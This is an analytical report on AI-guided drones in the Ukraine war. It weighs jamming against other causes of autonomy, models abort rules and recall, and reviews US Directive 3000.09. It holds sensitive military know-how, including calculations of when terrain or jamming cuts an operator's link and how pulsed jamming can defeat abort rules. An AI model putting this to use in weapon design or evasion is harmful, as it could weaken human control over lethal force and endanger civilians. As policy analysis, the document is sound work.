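Target lock was common by then. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported on 29 October that dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's guidance module. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former drone operator, said in August that a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones have target lock, according to 24 Канал. This is an informed impression rather than a count, but it suggests a large change from 2024, when more than 99 percent of new Ukrainian drones came without such guidance.

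Zhluktenko also gave an example in which the link fails without jamming. The Hornet, a strike drone from Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through Starlink but can lose the signal in sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive. Target lock then completes the attack, so the drone's final dive may itself end the operator's chance to recall it.

At a demonstration outside Kyiv, a pilot locked the drone onto a moving car, and the head of the company's test team told NPR that humans select the target. But the drone's neural network was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company, told NPR that image recognition and software can let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a human. A drone sold for target lock thus already carries much of what it would need for target acquisition, and the choice of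 target stays with the pilot largely because of design and policy.

The Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, comes closer to crossing that line. LB.ua reports that its AI helps it pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and follow it to impact, and that it can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using the drone in March 2026. As with the Mini Harpy, the mode its users select may determine whether a human chooses the target.

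The evidence for autonomous acquisition in combat is much thinner, and most of it comes from Ukraine.

| | Target lock | Autonomous acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Dozens of units use one model alone | One test near Bakhmut; further tests in Crimea in 2026 |
| Russia | In use, without a reliable count | V2U since February 2025; Molniya in Zaporizhzhia since about May 2026 |
| Deaths attributed to it | No separate count | At least two soldiers near Bakhmut; three civilians in Zaporizhzhia |

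Until the recent trials, Meduza writes, both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. By late August, no deaths from those tests had been reported. UNIAN reports that a Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. His statement covers only his own unit, so it does not rule out tests elsewhere.

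The scale of Russian use is harder to estimate. Beskrestnov described mass use in early July, while the reports after the New York Times investigation call the system experimental. Both could be accurate if Russia was running a large trial in one region, with groups of about six drones arriving in waves, but neither description includes a number. NPR also reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine warned that AI may be leading battlefield decisions by 2027.

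## How much of the shift jamming explains

The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna to link it to an operator, so nobody could have recalled it even without jamming. Jamming may have persuaded its designers to leave out the link, but other pressures could have led to the same design. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, lists speed, cost and resistance to jamming as main reasons for autonomy in weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, includes terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth among the things that cut drones off from their operators.

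The remedy depends on the cause of the shift. A better radio helps an operator who has lost the signal but does little for an army with too few people to watch the video.

### Losing the link behind a treeline

At the frequencies most small drones use, radio travels roughly in straight lines, so the operator's antenna needs a fairly clear view of the drone. Suppose the operator is 10 km from a target on flat ground, and a row of trees 15 m tall stands 200 m from the target on the operator's side. At that distance, the operator's line of sight over the treetops is almost horizontal, so it passes about 15 m above the target, and the trees hide everything below it.

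A drone diving in a straight line at an angle θ to the ground drops out of view with 15 / sin θ metres left to fly. The table assumes a speed of 100 km/h. Its last column leaves out the final 39 m, where the drone could no longer turn far enough to miss by 10 m.

| Dive angle | Distance left when the trees hide the drone | Time left | Usable abort time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 172 m | 6.2 s | 4.8 s |
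| 10° | 86 m | 3.1 s | 1.7 s |
| 20° | 44 m | 1.6 s | 0.2 s |
| 30° | 30 m | 1.1 s | None |

By the same measure, a jammer that breaks the uplink at 300 m removes 9.4 seconds. Trees therefore matter mainly in shallow attacks, but hills can remove as much time as a jammer. A ridge 60 m high and 1 km from the target would block the uplink for the last 370 m of a 10° dive, or about 13 seconds.

In practice the link would fade gradually, because leaves weaken a signal without blocking it and some of the signal bends over the treetops. Jajcay reports that a tall building or hill put some targets out of reach altogether. A relay drone can help, as it can with jamming. Hovering 200 m up and 1 km from the target, it could have a clear line of sight to the target over the 15 m trees.

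At longer ranges the Earth blocks the signal. Over flat ground, an antenna on a 10 m mast can reach a drone about 54 km away if the drone is flying at 100 m, but only about 26 km away once it has descended to 10 m. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a study for the Institute for the Study of War, describes a Russian drone with a range of up to 80 km that reportedly selected its own targets. Near the end of that range, its operators would have needed a satellite or a relay to recall it, even without jamming.

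### Moving targets, unskilled pilots and too few people

Signal lag makes moving targets hard to hit under manual control. With a lag of two to three seconds, a truck driving at 50 km/h is 28 to 42 m from where the pilot sees it. With onboard software that reacts within a tenth of a second, the gap is at most 1.4 m. This is a good reason to automate the last seconds of an attack, although early systems did not always deliver the benefit. Stepanenko cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years and said in May 2025 that they still had trouble following moving targets. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris.

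Armies would want automation even without jamming, because it also makes up for a lack of pilot skill. Jajcay writes that a basic Ukrainian pilot's course takes about five weeks, that proficiency can take months, and that even experienced pilots routinely miss or crash into trees and power lines. CSIS's 2025 study found that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

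The shortage of people is a different problem from jamming. According to *Defining Autonomy*, one FPV strike typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* puts Russia's manpower advantage at about three to one.

Target lock barely eases this shortage. If the pilot locks on at 1 km, the software flies the last 36 seconds of a mission of about 15 minutes, or 4 percent of it. The crew still has to prepare the drone, fly it to the area and find the target. To reduce the number of people needed, one crew would have to run many drones at once, which would require software to do much of the searching. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the TFL-1 module, told Kyiv Independent that he still hopes full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

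The shortage of operators therefore does little to explain target lock, but it is a strong reason to want autonomous target acquisition. It also threatens recall in a way that resilient links cannot fix. If one person launches 100 drones, most of their video will go unwatched even if every link works perfectly.

CSIS's 2025 study gives another motive, removing soldiers from direct combat, which it calls the Ukrainian military's central objective. Remote control can also achieve this. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People operated all the robots from a distance.

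### Targets too fast to steer at

Interceptor drones, which hunt other drones in the air, are the clearest example of why automation is useful even without jamming. Kyiv Independent reports that Russia's Shahed-type attack drones have become faster and now manoeuvre to avoid interception. An operator on the ground sees each manoeuvre late and cannot feel gusts of wind.

An operator can aim ahead of a target that flies straight, however fast it is, but a turning target is harder to hit. If a Shahed suddenly accelerates sideways at 10 m/s², it moves 1.25 m off its expected path in half a second, which is about half its wingspan. In two seconds it moves 20 m, so an interceptor whose operator sees the turn that late will probably miss. Software that reacts in a tenth of a second has only 5 cm to correct.

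Losing the ability to abort usually matters less when an interceptor is attacking a Shahed, because a Shahed has nobody on board. It still matters when falling debris could cause harm or the interceptor may have locked onto the wrong aircraft.

### What less jamming would have changed

In Jajcay's records, 43 percent of sorties hit and 31 percent were lost to enemy jamming. Ukrainian jamming accounted for about 3 percent and interference from other drones for at least 3 percent. On about another 10 percent, the drone hit the target but the charge failed to explode. Roughly 10 percent failed for other reasons, including terrain, pilot error and flat batteries. Jamming by both sides thus caused about 34 of every 57 failures, or 60 percent.

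If the 34 jammed sorties had gone as well without jamming as the other 66, the team's hit rate would have been 65 percent (43 out of 66). Target lock would then have had much less to improve. At best, it might rescue every sortie that failed for a reason other than a faulty charge. Such failures make up 47 of every 100 sorties with jamming and about 20 without it.

Without jamming, the module would still have been worth buying if it worked well. The Kyiv Independent gives its price as roughly $70, which adds 14 percent to the cost of a $500 sortie, so it pays for itself if the hit rate rises by the same proportion. That means going from 43 to 49 percent with jamming, by rescuing 6 of the 47 sorties, or from 65 to 74 percent without it, by rescuing 9 of the 20. On these figures, target lock would probably have spread without jamming, but more slowly and mostly among less skilled pilots.

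This estimate rests on only one team's experience and may be biased in both directions. The 31 percent is partly the result of commanders who insisted on flying when they were almost certain that jammers were running. But the team turned down some missions because of interference, weather or technical problems, and counting those lowers its success rate to between 20 and 30 percent. That implies that 30 to 53 percent of requested sorties never took off, some of them because of jamming. Most of the team's targets had already been hit by another weapon, so presumably few were moving, and the records may understate how much target lock helps against vehicles on the road.

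A better test would compare the same units, with and without the module, in sectors with few jammers and sectors with many. Neither Jajcay's totals nor CSIS's headline hit rates are broken down that way. Jajcay says that FPV operations became "effectively impossible" whenever jammers were on, but he gives no hit rate for days when they were off.

A cruder comparison, between FPV drones and interceptors, suggests that jamming mattered more than target speed in driving automation. Interceptors chase faster targets, but they often fly far behind the front, where they probably meet less Russian jamming. If speed had been the main reason, interceptors should have been automated first. Instead, Kyiv Independent found that target lock was fairly standard on FPV drones while most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI. But interceptors are a newer weapon, and a small, fast target in the air is harder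 to track, which may also explain why they lag.

The timing also suggests that jamming contributed to the shift. Stepanenko dates the growing Russian and Ukrainian interest in machine vision to mid-2023, when Russian jammers were multiplying, and says Ukraine pursued it because drones were losing their signal before reaching the target. The earlier American drones, which met almost no jamming, stayed under continuous human control, although their much bigger crews are another possible reason.

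But jamming did not always lead to autonomy. Stepanenko found that when machine vision proved unreliable in 2024 and early 2025, both armies began producing more fibre-optic drones. In May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day of the drones that select their own targets, or at most about 1,500 a month. That is 3 percent of the 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month that a Russian developer claimed for the country that September.

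The location of the jammers also matters. Target lock works well against a jammer beside the target, because the pilot can lock on before the drone reaches it. The head of a Ukrainian drone company told Stepanenko's sources in summer 2024 that Russia was instead placing its jammers along the front line, which made it hard to keep a connection after launch. A pilot who loses the video before the target comes into view has nothing to lock onto. Such jamming gives an army a reason to want fibre-optic control, a drone that can cross the jammed area alone, or autonomous target acquisition.

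### The case for jamming as the main cause

The RNT Foundation's *More GNSS Jamming = More AI controlled weapons faster* (2026), a short post reprinted from LinkedIn, makes the causal claim most bluntly. It argues that people who perfect jamming are speeding up the development of weapons "where the human is completely out of the loop". Its example is the Chernika-2, a drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored satellite maps, then locks onto its target visually.

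The example supports less than the post claims. The jamming blocks satellite navigation rather than the operator's link, and a drone can navigate by maps and still wait for a person's approval. The post also does not say who chooses the Chernika-2's target. If people choose it before launch, the drone belongs with the older image-matching missiles.

Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, goes further and calls for weapons that can complete a whole mission without satellite navigation, outside data or human supervision. He expects people to keep setting the goals for the next few years but wants systems that can choose their own missions within five years. He writes that if a military cannot count on a link, "the only option" is to give the machine enough intelligence to operate alone. Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous systems, so he has a commercial interest in this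 conclusion.

Autonomous terminal guidance was not the only option even when Goncharuk wrote, since both armies were already flying fibre-optic drones in large numbers. He also cites the shortage of pilots, and this part of his argument would hold even if the radio link never failed.

His most persuasive example is a ground robot that loses its link while carrying a wounded soldier and stops in the line of fire. Continuing alone is clearly safer in that case. But when an attack drone loses its link, people near the target are safer if it stops. Arguing for autonomy under jamming in general obscures this difference.

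### Autonomy as a fallback, and doubts about removing the operator

Many supporters of target lock accept that jamming caused the shift but deny that it leads to weapons without human control. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe some last-mile autonomy as a "fail-safe" that completes the mission when interference cuts the operator off. They distinguish it from weapons that make the final choice of target within limits people have set, and expect designers to restrict when the fallback can take over.

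This is a fair description of target lock, but "fail-safe" is an odd name for it. Engineers usually use the word for a system that fails into a harmless state, such as a train whose brakes come on when the air pressure drops. The fallback that Wood and colleagues describe keeps the attack going, which protects the mission from jamming but leaves bystanders less safe. Armies could also rely on this fallback often. If jamming is present at almost every target worth hitting, it becomes the normal way to finish a strike.

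Others share Valle's doubt that removing the operator has much military value. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the Ukrainian guidance company Sine Engineering, told Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy, and pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous resources on self-driving without producing a car that people could fully trust. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI in drones. She said that software could tell a tank from a person, but that distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, was still an unsolved problem.

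Her point gives commanders a selfish reason to keep the operator, since a drone that cannot recognise its own side is dangerous to launch where the armies are mixed together. That reason is weaker far behind enemy lines, where there are no friendly troops to hit, but even there autonomous acquisition does not automatically follow. Many of Ukraine's long-range drones fly beyond radio contact, yet Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let them select targets, because they spend so long over Russian cities and civilians. Planners can give them fixed targets instead. The later tests in Crimea suggest that Ukrainian commanders were willing to make exceptions.

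### What buyers ask for

Ukrainian buyers cite jamming as a reason for wanting AI targeting. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* reports that the military's AI centre wants AI throughout the force, including last-mile targeting that defeats jamming, with humans still deciding whether to fire. The centre is asking for target lock, which gives little support to the claim that jamming makes buyers want weapons that choose their own targets.

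American officials have given other reasons for the shift. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the US military's adoption of drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and that he promised to join procurement to operations at scale. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the aim as fixing an acquisition system that is too slow for the technology. *Hegseth Announces New Autonomous Warfare Command to Transform Drone Warfare* (Chastain, 2026) quotes a line about cheap computing and commercial manufacturing spreading low-cost precision strike.

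Jamming is not among these reasons or in the command's approved mission. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes that mission from a memo of 30 November, including the phrases "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. The command needs approval from Congress, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026).

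These statements are weak evidence that jamming is unimportant to American planners. A speech about reorganisation need not list every technical motive, and the Pentagon had given jamming as a reason for autonomy years earlier, in its CODE programme. The new command would include remotely controlled machines, so its name does not show that operators will be unable to recall its weapons. But its stated goals of mass and low cost would create pressure for autonomy even if every control link worked, because large numbers of cheap drones need either many operators or software to replace them.

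### Which premises hold

Most of the argument set out by 2019 holds for target lock. Jamming blocks ordinary radio links near defended targets, a drone in its last seconds cannot wait for the signal to return, and the growing use of target lock shows that many commanders prefer drones that continue the attack when the link is lost. The argument fails only in its premise that the drone must find its own target. Jamming is therefore probably the main reason target lock has spread on FPV drones, while pilots' lack of skill and the difficulty of hitting moving targets are lesser reasons.

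The argument is much weaker for autonomous acquisition. Distance can break the link without a jammer, and the Molniya's designers didn't include one. A drone that loses its link early in the flight often has options other than abandoning the mission or searching for a target autonomously. Commanders also differ in their preferences, since Russia has used autonomous acquisition in combat while Ukrainian forces have mostly left the choice of target to people. Onboard search becomes necessary mainly when a target may have moved and no one can look for it, either because jamming has cut the video or because there are too few operators. Jamming adds to the demand for onboard search when it cuts the video. When operators are scarce, ending the jamming would restore the link, but there might still be no one available to use it to stop the attack.

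## Abort rules on board and in policy, 2012 to 2026

An onboard abort rule works without a radio link or an operator watching the video, so it can stop attacks that no one could stop remotely because of jamming or a shortage of operators. But it covers only the conditions that people set before launch, and it also stops some attacks that a commander would have wanted.

### What a weapon can do when its link drops

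A weapon that loses its link can continue the attack, wait for the signal, fly home, disarm or destroy itself. Fewer of these responses remain possible as it nears the target.

| Response | What it requires | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A target lock, fixed coordinates or onboard search | The whole attack, with no recall |
| Wait | Fuel or battery power, and enough distance to turn away | The attack may resume later |
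| Return | Power for the trip and navigation that works under jamming | An armed drone flies back towards its own side |
| Disarm | A charge that the software can make safe in flight | The drone still falls or hits something |
| Self-destruct | Enough distance from people | Blast and fragments |

Disarming the warhead may still help in the last 39 m, where an FPV drone flying at 100 km/h can no longer turn far enough to miss by 10 m. A 3 kg drone at that speed hits with about 1,200 joules, which could easily kill the person it strikes, but disarming it protects people a few metres away because there is no blast. A drone that destroys itself just short of the target may do much the same harm as a completed strike.

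Engineers can also let a weapon continue, but only within limits on time, area and target confidence.

A time limit stops the attack if too long has passed since the last human judgement. Suppose the charge is dangerous out to 20 m, and the operator's last picture showed nobody within 50 m of the target. Somebody running towards the target at 5 m/s would cross the 30 m between in 6 seconds, and somebody walking at 1.5 m/s would take 20. A drone flying at 100 km/h that loses its link 300 m out arrives in 11 seconds, by which time the runner would be in danger but the walker would not. A 20-second limit would allow that attack, but it would stop a drone that lost its link at 1 km, 36 seconds from impact. No practical limit would protect people in passing cars, because a car at 50 km/h crosses the 30 m in about 2 seconds.

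An area limit, like the human-drawn map in the Swedish test, depends on accurate navigation, which jamming can disrupt. If the drone may be up to 100 m from its estimated position, it has to treat the outer 100 m of a 1 km square as forbidden to guarantee that it stays inside. That leaves 64 percent of the area, and an error of 250 m leaves only 25 percent.

A confidence limit stops the attack if the software's recognition score falls below a threshold. The earlier truck example shows the trade-off. Protecting bystanders requires a separate check for people nearby.

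Onboard software can make the final abort decision closer to the target than even a well-connected operator can. Because of signal lag, an operator has to send the last useful command when the drone is roughly 95 to 120 m from the target, while software that reacts in a tenth of a second can decide at about 42 m. With the cheap wide-angle camera described earlier, a person who is six pixels tall at 100 m is 14 pixels tall at 42 m. The software therefore has a more detailed final image, although it may interpret that image less well than an operator would.

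### Why an onboard rule is not recall

An onboard rule can abort a strike only for reasons that somebody foresaw and that the weapon's sensors can detect. People surrender by raising their hands, waving a cloth, or climbing out of a vehicle and walking away. Developers could train software to recognise some of these signs, but the raised arms of a person 14 pixels tall are four or five pixels long. An operator with the same picture would also struggle to see them, but might have heard by radio that the vehicle's crew was giving up.

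Planners can program a weapon to abort after the hour of a ceasefire agreed before launch, but they cannot do this for one agreed during the flight. The same problem arises when orders change during the flight. For example, headquarters may learn that its own troops have just taken the target trench, while the drone's camera still shows a trench with soldiers in it, which matches the planned target.

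The longer a weapon is out of contact, the greater the risk that news will arrive too late to stop it. A Harpy that searches for nine hours is beyond recall nearly 3,000 times as long as an FPV drone that loses its link 11 seconds before impact. If ceasefires and new orders come at random times, the chance of one coming too late is also roughly 3,000 times as high. In the last seconds of an FPV strike, the people most exposed are those who surrender or walk up to the target. A low-data-rate abort signal, which can still get through after the operator can no longer steer, would help in both cases if somebody knew to send it.

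Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The rule depends on somebody being able to act on that information. When the link is down and nobody is watching, a mistake may not become apparent to anyone who could stop the strike.

Engineers can get closer to recall by having the operator's station send a "continue" message every second and programming the weapon to abort if several in a row fail to arrive. The operator can then call off the strike by stopping the messages, which makes this a form of consent control renewed every second. An enemy jammer can also trigger the abort, so the arrangement protects defended targets as well as bystanders.

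### Veto, consent and an onboard check compared

A worked example shows how much an onboard check could add. Suppose the link is available in 30 percent of attacks. An operator with a link catches 80 percent of wrong targets and never stops a valid attack. The onboard check works in every attack, catches half of the wrong targets and wrongly stops 10 percent of valid attacks. These figures are illustrative and do not come from combat.

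Under veto control, the operator prevents a wrong strike only if the link works and they notice the mistake. The chance of both is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent, so the other 76 percent of wrong strikes go ahead. If the software's errors are independent of the operator's, adding the onboard check stops half of those. That leaves 38 percent, so the operator and the onboard check together prevent 62 percent.

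Under consent control, a wrong strike happens only if the link works and the operator misses the mistake. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, so consent control prevents 94 percent of wrong strikes. But it also stops every valid attack in which the link is down.

The last two columns of the table assume that 20 of every 100 planned attacks are aimed at a wrong target.

| Arrangement | Wrong strikes prevented | Valid attacks that proceed | Wrong strikes per 100 attacks | Valid strikes per 100 attacks |
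|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto alone | 24% | 100% | 15.2 | 80 |
| Onboard check alone | 50% | 90% | 10 | 72 |
| Veto and onboard check | 62% | 90% | 7.6 | 72 |
| Consent alone | 94% | 30% | 1.2 | 24 |
| Consent and onboard check | 97% | 27% | 0.6 | 21.6 |

The operator is a better judge than the onboard check, but the check prevents about twice as many wrong strikes as the operator's veto because the operator has no link in 70 percent of attacks. The veto would prevent more only if the link were available in more than 62.5 percent of attacks.

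Consent control looks safe partly because it stops most valid attacks as well as most wrong ones. A fairer comparison holds the number of valid strikes equal. To make 72 valid strikes, an army using consent control would have to plan 300 attacks instead of 100. It would then make 3.6 wrong strikes, compared with 7.6 under the veto and onboard check. At $500 per sortie, the extra 200 attacks would cost $100,000, or $25,000 for each wrong strike avoided. An army could probably afford the extra drones, but it might not have enough pilots, and many targets would be gone before the second or third attempt.

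Whether the errors are independent matters little in this example. The veto and check together would prevent 59 percent of wrong strikes if the check caught only mistakes that the operator would also have caught, and 65 percent if it caught everything the operator missed.

The kind of mistake matters more. Suppose a quarter of the wrong targets became wrong only after launch, because of a surrender or a new order, and the onboard check catches none of these. The veto and check together then prevent 52.5 percent of wrong strikes instead of 62 percent, while consent control still prevents 94 percent.

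The link may also fail less often when the drone is attacking the wrong target. Jammers tend to be near military equipment, so a drone heading for a civilian truck by mistake may be more likely to stay connected. If the link were available in 60 percent of those attacks, the veto alone would prevent 48 percent of them. A civilian standing next to a tank that carries a jammer would not benefit.

### Withdrawing permission at once and restoring it slowly

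An onboard rule also has to cover what happens when conditions improve. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its datalink and reliable satellite navigation while smoke or decoys degrade its view. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the target track steadies for a few seconds. If one good reading is enough to restore permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon attacks by briefly pausing the interference.

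Oktenli proposes that a weapon's permission to attack should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The weapon loses permission as soon as a required condition fails, and regains it only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed that evidence, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these. Engineers call this asymmetry hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses it to keep the boiler from repeatedly switching on and off around 20.

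Under the proposal, designers would list the evidence the weapon needs for each action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking, and write separate rules for losing and regaining permission. Permission would also lapse if the target track, navigation solution or software version changed before the attack. Testers would try to make the weapon regain permission too early, for example with pulsed jamming. Oktenli wants recovery times to vary by weapon, because a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians.

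One good frame is not enough. Suppose a decoy has spoiled the picture, but each frame still has a 1 percent chance of passing the check by accident. At 30 frames a second, the chance that at least one frame passes within 10 seconds is 95 percent, if the frames are independent. Requiring three uninterrupted seconds of good frames makes an accidental pass far less likely. The benefit would be smaller in practice than with independent frames, because neighbouring frames tend to share the same errors.

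If recovery is slow, a drone in its final dive usually can't regain permission to attack in time. During a three-second recovery at 100 km/h it flies 83 m, and it must turn away no later than 39 m from the target if permission has not returned. Any interruption that ends within about 122 m of the target therefore stops the attack, even if it lasted only a tenth of a second. This is good for bystanders, but it gives up much of the benefit armies buy target lock for.

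### Whether the rule would create a sanctuary

Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and create a sanctuary where the weapon cannot attack. Brief pulses might be enough, because the slow recovery that keeps pulsed jamming from triggering an attack also makes each pulse block attacks for longer. If permission to attack takes three seconds to return, a jammer that transmits for a tenth of a second every three seconds could keep it withdrawn while staying silent 97 percent of the time.

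Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors, navigation and communications, and that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is convincing when interference such as smoke or decoys has damaged the evidence about the target. It is less so when jamming has cut only the radio link, because a target-lock drone's camera still shows its target as clearly as before, and continuing the attack does defeat the jammer.

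He also argues that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It could stop attacking but still navigate, follow the target, relay data or return. Some kinds of target could remain open to attack if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while others would need fresh confirmation from outside. Letting the weapon rely on its own sensors makes the sanctuary smaller, but it means accepting attacks that nobody can recall. The sanctuary remains for targets that need outside confirmation.

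An army can still choose where to risk more wrong strikes and where to lose more valid ones. Suppose that 70 of the 100 attacks in the worked example are in open country, with 5 at wrong targets, and 30 are near civilians, with 15 at wrong targets. With the veto and onboard check everywhere, the army makes 7.6 wrong strikes and 72 valid ones. If it switches to consent control for only the 30 attacks near civilians, wrong strikes fall by 63 percent to 2.8, and valid strikes fall by 12.5 percent to 63.

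The enemy can then shelter only among civilians, which gives it a reason to put vehicles and jammers there. Oktenli's reply does not remove this part of the objection. But the shelter would be incomplete, because fibre-optic drones and artillery could still attack there. Of the two, only the fibre-optic drone lets an operator see who is near the target and turn the weapon away late in the attack, and artillery could be worse for the civilians. Oktenli reports no trial of his rule, so its effect on hit rates and wrong strikes is unknown.

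### Lost links in US Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy on such weapons is US Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), then replaced it with a new version under the same title (2023). Both versions require the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is internal policy for US forces, not a statute.

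The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. This was a condition for avoiding extra review. A weapon that did not meet it could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding.

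The rule governed how targets were chosen and did not protect the pilot's ability to call off a strike. A jammed drone with target lock could still hit the truck its pilot had picked, but one designed to abandon that truck and search for another would have needed senior approval.

The 2023 version of the directive dropped the sentence about lost communications. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, does not mention the deletion in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), a commentary limited to the most significant changes. Breaking Defense quotes Horowitz, a Pentagon official, as saying the revision was partly meant to include the department's newer AI policies.

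| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses communications | Must not select new targets, unless senior officials approve the system | No separate rule; a weapon with any autonomous mode generally needs senior approval |
| Weapon cannot complete the attack as intended | Terminate or "seek" operator input | Terminate or "obtain" operator input |
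| Limits on the attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon meets the requirements | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |

The deletion probably changed little for weapons meant to search for targets when jammed. Such a weapon has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs senior approval under the 2023 version anyway. That version also closes a possible loophole by stating that a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group". An operator therefore cannot keep a weapon in the semi-autonomous category by selecting "tanks" before the link fails. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the revision.

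The deletion could matter more for accidents, such as a target lock that slips to a passing car after the link fails. The 2012 wording required designers to prevent that outcome. Under the 2023 version, it would count as an unintended engagement, and designers must reduce the probability of those to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims.

The newer version is stricter about terminating attacks. Scharre points out that the added limit on area means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The change from "seek" to "obtain" may also matter. A jammed weapon that sends a request nobody receives has sought an operator's input but not obtained it, so if it has passed its limits, it has to terminate the attack.

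Neither version makes the loss of the link alone a reason to stop. Suppose an operator selects a truck and limits the drone to ten minutes and a 2 km area. If jamming cuts the link after eight minutes, the drone may continue because it is still within both limits, but it has to stop after ten. The directive thus requires something like the time and area limits of an onboard abort rule, but lets commanders and designers set those limits.

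The 2023 version also made supervision more dependent on communications. It exempts some operator-supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they attack only equipment. Scharre explains that the 2012 version required people to be in the same place as such a weapon so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version drops that requirement for networked defence and for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, so an operator may be able to stop these weapons only through a link that an enemy can jam.

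The 2023 definition of a supervised weapon may limit this risk. It requires that operators be able to intervene and terminate an attack before unacceptable damage occurs, even when the weapon has failed, and the glossary lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions suggest that a weapon does not count as supervised if jamming alone can prevent the operator from stopping an attack. The 2012 directive had a similar list, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that already included jamming, so the Pentagon was aware of this problem from the start.

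Many drones of the kind used in Ukraine may fall outside the directive. Both versions exclude munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones. This exclusion seems to cover plain FPV drones and fibre-optic drones. Adding target lock would probably bring the same drones under the directive, because software would then guide them to the target.

Testing could reveal more than the directive's wording does. According to Oktenli, the Pentagon's newer test manual calls for testing autonomous weapons with electronic attack, adversarial inputs and degraded states. He finds no standard record, however, of which actions the weapon had permission to take at each moment of the test. Such a record would show whether a jammed weapon stopped when it should have and whether it started again too soon.

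### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and therefore whether the 2023 wording on terminating attacks still stands.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could influence how the Pentagon treats lost links, though it does not mention them. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If this requirement applies to each drone in flight, it would favour a working link, since nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost contact. If it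 applies only to a type of drone as a whole, engineers might be able to meet it by studying the results and correcting the software before the next mission.

By contrast, a drone that finishes its attack under jamming fits the memorandum's definition of robustness better than one that turns back. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions outside those the designers intended. Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. Its mention of contract terms suggests that it is aimed mainly at suppliers. Read broadly, though, it supports the sanctuary objection, because an adversary could prevent the weapon's use by jamming it to trigger an abort rule.

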